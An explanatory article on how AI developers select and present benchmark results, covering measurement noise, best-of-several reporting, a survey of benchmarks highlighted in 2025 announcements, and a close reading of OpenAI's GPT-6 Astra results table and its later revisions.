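# How AI labs choose which benchmark results to present, and what headline scores say about overall capability

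## What a benchmark score measures and where choice enters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism of benchmarking, points out that developers like benchmarks because they are cheap and quick enough to run repeatedly during a model's development. When the model is ready, the developer publishes some of the results. The release announcement, which introduces the model, includes a few. The system card, a longer technical document on the model's evaluations and safety testing, usually includes more. Journalists, customers and rival labs then read the scores as a measure of how good the model is.

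The developer usually picks the tests, runs them on its own model and decides which results to publish. This makes a published score harder to interpret than it looks, even when every reported figure is correct.

### Kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark tests what a model can recall and work out from a question alone. GPQA Diamond, a common example, has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers, from which the model picks one. A coding benchmark tests how well a model writes or repairs software. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a bug report from a real Python project and has to change the code so that the failing tests pass and nothing else breaks.

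Tasks in tool-use benchmarks require a model to call outside tools, such as a search engine or a company's booking software. In a typical τ²-bench task, one language model plays an airline customer who wants a flight, and the model being tested must use the booking system while following the airline's policy.

In an agentic benchmark, the model takes many steps in an environment, often a whole computer. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a task in which the model files an expense claim. The model has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email inbox and a bank's website, notice a new email that changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting the claim. The benchmark's median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

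These kinds of benchmark overlap a good deal. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as building the Linux operating system's kernel from its source code. Each task comes with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). That makes it both a coding benchmark and an agentic one, but Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash lists it under "Coding" and keeps the "Agentic" heading for two tool-use tests. So whether agentic scores have risen faster than coding scores depends partly on how the benchmarks are classified.

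### What a score belongs to

A score such as "85% on GPQA Diamond" describes a model together with the setup used to test it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, says that a test of an agent measures the model and its harness working together. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and time limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, puts the harness's effect on one popular coding test at up to 11% for GPT-5. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows with measurements that the test machine's memory also matters, since an agent with more memory available can try things that would crash a smaller machine.

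The model version also matters, because a product name often covers several versions that a company updates over time. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers, matters as well.

A score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is about 42%. Either could be the right measure to report. A programmer who can check the output may need only one good answer, while an airline wants its booking agent to work every time.

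The last step is grading, in which a person or program turns the model's work into a score. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab published two scores for the same runs of Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in its June 2026 tests. The model completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, but it scored 54.8% when each task gave partial credit for the steps it got right (there are about 27 checkpoints per task). Partial credit makes sense for long tasks, since an agent that misses one final check has done better than one that did nothing. Still, a reader who sees only "54.8%" may well think the model finishes half of its tasks. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but failed the test as written.

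### Where the developer chooses

A developer can choose from dozens of benchmarks and often has a good reason to drop an old one. Once every strong model scores near the top, a test no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests that models saturated within months, though their makers had expected them to stay hard for years. It also cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found that 2% to 42% of questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark. Cost can also influence the choice. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent leaderboards, lists a single run of Claude Opus 4.7 through OSWorld 2.0 at about $3,870. A company that sells a coding assistant will naturally care most about coding benchmarks.

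The same freedom lets a developer favour the tests that its model wins. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the missing ones. Outsiders can do little more than wonder, because they can't tell whether a missing test was never run or its result was left unpublished.

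The choice of test settings is harder to judge. Running a model at its highest reasoning effort is a fair way to find out what it can do, which is why Epoch AI uses each model's best score across settings in its capability index. But a customer on the default setting may get worse results. A harness built around one model can also show that model at its best, but it makes comparison with other models harder and risks being tuned to the test. The clearest problem arises when conditions differ between columns of the same table. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, with step-by-step reasoning and 87.2% without it. Chan recounts that OpenAI presented the higher figure beside rivals' scores from tests without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in the caption how GPT-4o had been tested, but not that the other models had been tested differently.

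Developers can have good reasons not to publish a result. Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 model on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. Developers also test unfinished versions that no customer will use. But if developers can leave out results for reasons like these, they can also leave them out because the scores are bad.

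A few published results become headline scores, which appear in the opening text or lead chart. Space there is limited, and it seems reasonable to use it for results that reflect what is new about the model or the work it is meant for. A choice between 20.6% and 54.8% would also shape a reader's impression most there, because the footnotes are much further down.

Finally, the developer decides which rivals to show. It may pick models of similar price, or simply those with published results. The scores for rivals and older models (comparator scores) often come from the rivals' own reports. Google does this by default for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it uses the main rivals' results at the highest reasoning setting where they exist, which is fairly generous to them. A borrowed score may be out of date. In 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for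 the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan thought the choice "wasn't unreasonable" and still judged Claude 3 slightly the better model, so a flattering comparison can be honest and even lead to the right conclusion.

### The noise in a single score

Some of the differences in a results table are luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of the questions on a test as a random draw from a huge pool of similar questions. Nobody much cares how a model does on these particular 198 questions; the interest is in how it would do on the pool. The score is an estimate of that, and its standard error gives the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

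SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is compatible with anything from roughly 80% to 90%. The same score on MMLU, with its 16,000 or so questions, would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. Agentic benchmarks tend to be small because the tasks are expensive to build and run, and with 108 tasks the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 has a standard error of almost 4 points.

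In the table accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The scores of six equally good models, each tested once, would spread about that much by chance, which is another sign that the benchmark is saturated.

The formula can understate the noise. Some tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss them together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gave.

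Comparing two models' scores adds noise. If each model scores around 85% on a separate draw of 198 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, but the difference between them has a standard error of 3.6 points. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can reduce this error, because variation in difficulty that affects both models cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points. This method requires the individual answers, which are missing when a score is copied from a rival's announcement. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for this kind of analysis, includes a re-analysis of one public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

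### Reporting the best of several results

Suppose a developer tests a model on GPQA Diamond in six equally good settings, each with a true score of 85%, and publishes the highest result. If the noise is independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest of the six will on average be 1.27 standard errors, or 3.2 points, above the true score, so the developer can expect to publish about 88%. The developer would be reporting honestly, in the sense that the model did score 88% on that run. But on fresh questions, the same setting would average 85%.

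The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of three is about 0.85 standard errors above the true score, and the best of 27 is about 2 standard errors above it.

The number 27 has a history. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies test many versions and publish only the one they preferred. They prove that picking the best of two or more noisy scores always biases the result upward on average. They also tried it, entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. (Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, so a company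 that picks the best of 27 probably does get a somewhat better model. The bias is only the part of the lead that comes from luck.)

Two things reduce the effect in practice. The six settings usually face the same 198 questions, so their noise is correlated. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, all six scores fall together, which gives no setting an edge over the others. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess drops from 3.2 points to about 2.3. Settings also tend to differ in quality. If high reasoning effort is much better than low, the high-effort score will nearly always be the maximum, so chance has little effect on which setting comes out on top.

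Even so, a real example shows an effect of similar size. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%, differences too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. Reporting only the best score would give a result 3 points above the middle of that range.

Developers' conventions on this differ. OpenAI states under its GPT-6 Astra tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Google reported first-attempt scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash and averaged several runs on the smaller benchmarks, which reduces noise rather than selecting a favorable run. According to Steel.dev, recent OSWorld 2.0 scores include a five-run average from Anthropic, a maximum over effort levels from OpenAI and a best of three runs from Google, so a league table that ranks them does not compare the models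 on the same basis.

### Three questions about a headline score

People who distrust a headline score may doubt different things about it, and separating these doubts is useful because different evidence is relevant to each.

A score is accurate if somebody else who ran the same test in the same way would get about the same result. Developers' GPQA scores seem to be accurate in this sense. Epoch AI compared their figures for a selection of top models with its own runs and found no significant differences. This kind of check would catch gross inflation, but with a standard error of two or three points, it could easily miss the modest inflation that comes from reporting the best of six scores.

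A table of accurate scores can still mislead if the omitted results differ from the published ones. To check whether the selection is representative, readers need the omitted results, either from outside evaluators or from the developer's own longer documents, because rerunning the published tests only checks the scores already in the table.

Performance on one benchmark predicts performance on others fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. But a test can rank models well and still give a poor idea of how much work they can do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original OSWorld benchmark, but completed only about a fifth of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Both scores can be right, because the median task in the original took a person about two minutes.

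## Which benchmarks developers put in their announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the benchmarks that 11 prominent developers highlighted in their 2025 model announcements. Seven of the developers are from the US and Europe (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are from China (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The list comes from a manual review of the announcements for 139 model releases. A benchmark counts as highlighted if it appears anywhere in an announcement, so the term covers much more than the headline scores. About a fifth of the releases (27) came with no benchmarks. The other 112 highlighted 231 different benchmarks in total.

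The survey leaves out system cards because Baack and colleagues wanted to know what companies advertise to the general public. Of the 139 models it covers, anyone can download 104 (94 are open-weight and 10 are fully open-source), while the other 35 are closed. The overall averages therefore reflect open models more than closed flagships such as GPT or Claude.

### A small common core and a long tail

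Some companies release far more models than others, and a plain count of mentions would let their habits dominate. Baack and colleagues instead rank benchmarks by a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that appears in 25 releases scores 5 if they all come from one company and about 11 if they come from five.

By this measure, the most popular benchmark of 2025 was AIME 2025, which uses the questions from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. GPQA Diamond came second and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, came third. SWE-bench Verified, arguably the only agentic test in the top 15, was seventh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, was ninth. Ten of the 15 are classed at least partly as maths tests, including GPQA Diamond,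 although its questions are all chemistry, physics or biology in the paper's own breakdown.

AIME 2025, the most popular test of the year, has only 30 questions, so its scores are very noisy. A score of 90% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, more than twice that of the same score on GPQA Diamond.

Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. (These percentages fit a base of 94 releases, probably because the analysis treats different sizes of the same model as one release.) Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

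Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models. That seems right, but the 63.2% figure makes the problem look a bit worse than it is. It gives a test that one company used once the same weight as AIME 2025. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, and developers have no reason to run the same tests on a video generator and a coding model. There is also some overlap, since 74.5% of the announcements include at least one of five well-known knowledge tests (GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam).

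The benchmarks that developers report in common consist mostly of exam questions. In 2025, there were far fewer shared results for comparing two models as agents.

Different groups of developers also favor different benchmarks. GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western companies and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranks first among open-weight models and 14th among closed ones. MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, ranks second in the West and 30th in China, perhaps because fewer of the Chinese models accept images. These differences make it especially hard to compare an American closed model with a Chinese open one from their announcements, a comparison many buyers want to make.

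Comparisons over time are also harder because the benchmarks change quickly. In the survey, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so many older models will have no published score on them.

### One test under several headings

Companies may present the same benchmark as evidence of different things. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it that way. Baack and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had listed it under reasoning, and that DeepSeek and Z.ai had also listed it under agentic abilities. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has filed it under "text".

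Some of this is harmless, because hard programming problems do require reasoning and "text" is more a table heading than a claim about ability. Some of the other 46.3% may have had no label, since the dataset leaves that field blank when an announcement gives none.

The agentic label is a bigger problem, because a self-contained programming task gives the model no environment to act in. A reader who accepted the label in such a table would mistake an ordinary coding test for an agentic one.

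### The move towards agentic tests

During 2025, maths, coding and general reasoning benchmarks became less common in announcements, while agentic benchmarks became steadily more common.

The highlighted benchmarks for agentic skills also tend to be newer than those for maths and coding. All 12 that Baack and colleagues classify as tests of strategic planning came out in 2025, as did seven of the 13 that test whether a model can use several tools together. Developers highlighted 14 maths benchmarks from 2024 and eight from 2025, while for coding the numbers were nine and seven. The agentic categories grew even though some decline would be expected in every category, because benchmarks from late 2025 had only weeks to appear in an announcement.

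The apparent size of the shift depends on how the benchmarks were classified. One author assigned the categories according to what each benchmark's makers claim to measure, and the co-authors reviewed them. This method would overstate the shift if makers started calling their tests agentic because the word had become fashionable. It can also understate the shift, since SWE-bench Verified is classified as coding rather than agentic, even though the model works through many steps in a real codebase.

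In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) set out to check important benchmarks for faulty tasks, and used developers' own choices to decide which benchmarks were important. They took every benchmark from the main results tables of five releases from March and April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7. They kept those that at least two of the five reports cited, reasoning that a test several developers chose independently is unlikely to be a one-off pick. They name 12 of these benchmarks in their account of the manual checks.

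| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Agentic? | In the 2025 top 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair bugs in Python projects | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repair bugs in other programming languages | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Carry out tasks in a computer terminal | Yes | No |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | Yes | No |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | Yes | No |
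| τ²-bench Telecom | Solve a phone customer's problem with the company's tools | Yes | No |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across many software tools | Yes | No |
| Finance Agent | Research questions about companies' finances | Yes | No |
| GDPval | Produce professional work such as reports | Borderline | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | No | Yes |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve olympiad maths problems | No | No |
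| MMMU-Pro | Answer college-level questions about images | No | No |

Eight of the 12 tests are agentic, compared with one of the top 15 in 2025, and only two tests appear on both lists. Wang and colleagues put only three of the 12 in their agentic and tool use category, mainly because they count the software tests as coding and Finance Agent as professional work. Five of the eight agentic tests don't involve writing software, so a move from exam questions to coding agents can't explain the whole change.

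The comparison with 2025 is rough. Two mentions in five reports is a low threshold, and the earlier survey did not include Moonshot or MiniMax. The list of 12 is also incomplete. The audit includes GPQA Diamond and a set of AIME problems, which probably recurred in the release reports too, because they are too old to have come from the audit's other source, a batch of conference papers from 2025. Adding them would make the agentic share eight of 14, still far above the 2025 figure.

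### Tests that developers make themselves

Developers sometimes highlight benchmarks they helped create. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks, about 16% of those surveyed, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on one of its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own, and more than half of the 36 date from 2025. Highlighted benchmarks now have more authors from industry than from academia (49.3% versus 33.0% for benchmarks from 2025).

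A company that designs a test chooses its tasks and can prepare its model for the format before rivals have seen it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a daily test of everyday tasks, gives a recent example. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, it highlighted its own biology test, BioMysteryBench, alongside outside tests such as Terminal-Bench. Anthropic may well have had a good reason, because a lab that cares about an ability nobody else tests has to build the test itself. But until other people run BioMysteryBench on other models, readers have very little to compare the score with.

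Companies also report some benchmarks that a competitor created, and whether rivals use a test matters more than who wrote it. OpenAI put together BrowseComp, GDPval and SWE-bench Verified, and the table above includes each one because at least one other company reported it. OpenAI doesn't always get the top score on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest BrowseComp score among four leading models, at 91.2%.

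### Saturated tests and other omissions

Missing results are harder to interpret than published ones. MMLU was once a standard test, but reports on the strongest models no longer include it. Agarwal and Jain found no scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max on MMLU, the maths test MATH-500, or the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports all four tests for its much smaller models, with best scores between 90.6% and 98.6%.

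Saturation is the innocent explanation, and it fits well here. If saturation is the reason, developers of strong models should all drop a test while developers of weaker ones keep it. The 2025 survey shows that pattern. MMLU ranks first among fully open-source models, sixth among open-weight models and 35th among closed ones. Claude Opus 5 is also unlikely to be bad at MMLU, since it scores 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, the harder version.

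Saturation doesn't explain every missing result, though. Companies don't drop saturated tests consistently. OpenAI still included GPQA Diamond in its results table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, long after the top models' scores had bunched together. Some results are also missing for tests on which models could still improve a lot. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult coding test, the best of the four frontier models Agarwal and Jain compared. Yet they found no published result for it on DeepSWE, another coding test, where the best reported score was 73.0%.

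A strategic explanation is more plausible in a case like that, because a company might leave out a test that a rival wins. But it might also never have run the test, and Agarwal and Jain decline to choose between these explanations. The company probably isn't hiding a general weakness at coding, since its model leads one hard coding test.

A company's choice of benchmarks is easier to assess when the company explains it. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally, it published an explanation with examples of unreliable grading, which Wang and colleagues could compare with the results of their own audit.

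Companies also rarely use safety scores to advertise a model. Baack and colleagues report that no benchmark in their dataset tests for bias, harm, or resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. This finding depends partly on where they looked, because companies usually put such results in system cards. It also depends on defining safety fairly narrowly, since their category for health benchmarks covers the safety of medical answers.

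### Are benchmarks "narrative devices"?

Baack and colleagues argue that companies now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. They point to industry's growing role in writing benchmarks, the tests developers create for their own models, and subjects that increasingly match the industry's talk of agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

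Their data support the claim about measurement. If most tests appear in only one company's announcements and companies list the same test under different headings, a buyer can't use the announcements to compare models across companies.

Counting benchmarks can't establish that developers choose them for storytelling. Companies were increasingly selling agents in 2025, which would explain the shift toward agentic tests whether they wanted to inform customers or impress them.

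The paper also examines the five knowledge tests in detail. The stated aim of MMMU and MMLU-Pro is to help track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level at which AI matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Baack and colleagues infer that a company which highlights these tests is implying that its model is closer to replacing human workers. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the company may just be using a familiar test without sharing its makers' aims. GPQA, for example, was built for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily verify, but a company that lists GPQA Diamond among its science results needn't have that purpose in mind. Testing the inference would require analysing the wording of the announcements or interviewing the people who write them.

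In July 2025, critics reported errors in the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The test kept spreading, and more than 60% of its mentions that year came after the criticism, which suggests that the criticism didn't put developers off. But the figure can't show whether the criticism slowed the test's spread, because a new test that is catching on will have most of its mentions late in the year anyway.

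Baack and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether selective presentation is getting worse. Chan had already complained in 2024 that tests were missing from the GPT-4o announcement.

Even with ten years of data, a more basic difficulty would remain. Suppose one company runs 40 tests and publishes its ten best results, while another runs ten tests and publishes them all. A survey of announcements would count ten benchmarks for each, and only the companies' internal records would show the difference.

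## The GPT-6 Astra announcement compared with its own results table

When an announcement includes a long results table, readers can see which of the published results the developer chose to emphasise, although they can't see the company's internal records. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 5 September, after several revisions, the table at the foot of the announcement had 40 rows. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and four rivals: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google.

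### The opening claims and the rows below them

OpenAI opens the announcement by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It then reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to work out; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also claims state-of-the-art results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

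The table supports most of this. Of the 27 rows that include a score for at least one rival, Astra has the highest score in 21, ties for first in one and trails in five. It beats Fable 5.1 in 15 of the 17 rows where both have scores.

Two of the five losses are on indexes compiled from several benchmarks by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models. None of the five appears in the announcement's opening paragraph.

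| Benchmark | Astra | Best rival in the table | In the opening paragraph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% (Fable 5.1 and Fable 5) | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) | Yes |
| ExploitBench | 100% | 70% (Opus 5) | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) | No |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) | No |
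| FrontierCode Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | No |
| FrontierCode Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | No |

Astra ranks fourth of the six models on the Intelligence Index, only 0.3 points ahead of Sol, although OpenAI calls it the world's most intelligent model. Willison (2026), in *10 posts tagged “gpt-6-astra”*, quotes the index makers' launch-day assessment, which also placed Astra behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI's table doesn't include that model, perhaps because it had only just come out.

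This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because a general index also depends on a choice of tests, and a different choice reversed the ranking within months. Almost at once, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests of professional work and gave private test questions more weight. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now four points ahead of Sol. After a second revision, Astra and Fable 5.1 were level at 53. By November, on version 5.0, Astra was eight points ahead (57 to 49), according to figures Google DeepMind printed for its own Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months and held them back during recent launches.

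OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" is harder to settle, but the mostly small margins fit "joint best" better than "best". A Claude model leads three of the six coding rows, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Two of Astra's three leads are also small: 0.3 points on DeepSWE and 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks and therefore a standard error of about 6 points for a single run. Its one larger lead, 6.1 points, is on a database test that OpenAI built for internal use. Still, no rival does as well across the coding rows. Fable 5.1 trails Astra on all five where it has a score, and Fable 5, which wins both FrontierCode rows, is 13 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

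The claim about browsing has a thin margin too. Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp and Opus 5 scores 90.8%.

The opening paragraph also differs from the table on ExploitBench. It gives Astra's score of 100% but leaves out the 39.0% Astra scored on a second version of the test. The original test uses older software flaws that a model may have read about in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI raised this concern itself and built the second version from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser from June to August 2026. Some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

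### Selection by emphasis, and some by omission

OpenAI published all of these rows further down the page, so it was selective mostly in which results it put at the top.

The rows also show signs of selection. On 10 September the Dutch version of OpenAI's page still had what looks like an older table of academic tests, since it lists Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of 3.8. It includes rows that are missing from the English page, for FrontierMath's easier tiers, theoretical computer science and Humanity's Last Exam without tools. It is unclear why OpenAI removed them. The Dutch table's row for Humanity's Last Exam with tools contains only the three Claude scores, so OpenAI also seems to have made a change against its own interest by later adding Astra's losing score of 57.2%.

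GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, may be a more important omission. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran an adapted version, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. OpenAI's heading for this area, "A step change in professional work", may still be fair, because Artificial Analysis also found Astra well ahead of Sol on two other tests of office work. OpenAI may not have run GDPval on Astra before the launch.

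### The empty cells

The table has 40 rows and four rivals, and 89 of the 160 cells for rivals' scores are empty. Gemini 3.8 Flash lacks 32 scores, Fable 5.1 lacks 23, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 lack 17 each. Thirteen rows have no rival score at all.

OpenAI says it left the two Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. That explains six of the table's empty cells, but not the missing Opus 5 and Gemini scores on the same tests. Other gaps are on OpenAI's internal tests, which rivals can't run themselves.

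Whatever the reasons for the gaps, they weaken the support for the opening claims. Opus 5 is the only rival with a score on ARC-AGI-3 or ExploitBench, so two of the three headline results have no comparison with Fable 5.1. The claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model has even less support. Five of the six alignment rows have no rival scores, and the sixth is an internal OpenAI test of safety in computer use. Astra does much better than Fable 5.1 on that test (2.4% bad outcomes against 9.5%), but one test by Astra's own developer can't show that it is more aligned than every other model.

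Fable 5.1 also has no score in any of the three computer-use rows, under a heading that calls Astra the world's best computer-use model. Later results don't settle which model would have scored higher. On OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of one of those tests, Google DeepMind reports 80.9% for Astra and 76.8% for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, lists 79.5% for Astra and 83.5% for Fable 5.1.

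The gaps also make it risky to count wins. Only seven rows have scores for all four rivals. Astra leads in four of those and trails in three, which is much closer than 21 wins in 27, though seven rows is a small sample and two of them come from the same benchmark.

### What the footnotes change

OpenAI reports Astra's best score at any effort level, so Astra's column can mix results from several settings. A customer has to choose one. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra costs $0.82 per task on the Intelligence Index at low effort and $3.26 at the highest. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it selected the rivals' scores the same way.

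OpenAI says it tested its models in a research environment or through its API, where the prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT, and that the output may be "slightly different". The difference is large for ExploitBench, which OpenAI ran without the released model's safeguards. It says the launch version will refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. The 100% score helps in judging how dangerous Astra could be, but ordinary customers can't get that performance.

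The most consequential footnote concerns ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI ran with its own harness. This harness keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, still the highest score of any model at the time.

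The choice of harness is defensible, since customers' own agents can use the same settings, but the comparison with Sol is harder to defend. The table gives Sol's score on the standard harness, 7.8%, while The Decoder reported that Sol had reached 38.3% with the two settings switched on. An OpenAI employee who co-wrote the July post explained on Hacker News that the 38.3% came from an easier, public set of games, and put Sol's likely score on the private set at roughly 30%. The employee accepted that the table's comparison wasn't like for like and said OpenAI didn't have the data for a better one. A jump from 30% to 99.9% would still be very large. But The Next Web (2026) reported the next day that Astra had scored 99.9% where its predecessor scored "just 7.8%", which is how most people who saw the table would read it.

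On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message with advice such as avoiding needless test files, reusing existing code and following the project's conventions. Even with this advice, Astra didn't rank first in either FrontierCode row. OpenAI says that the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product, and that it didn't tune the wording to the test. If so, the score may be a fair guide to what Codex users get. It's less fair for comparing Astra with models that had no such advice, and OpenAI doesn't report Astra's score without it.

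### Scores that changed after publication

In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then withdrew it for reasons it said it couldn't disclose but were unrelated to the scores. When the page came back later that afternoon, some of the numbers were different, and a few changed again over the next two days.

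| Score | First version | Changed to | On 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, the same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
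| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Astra's coding score also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%, and stayed there.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users.

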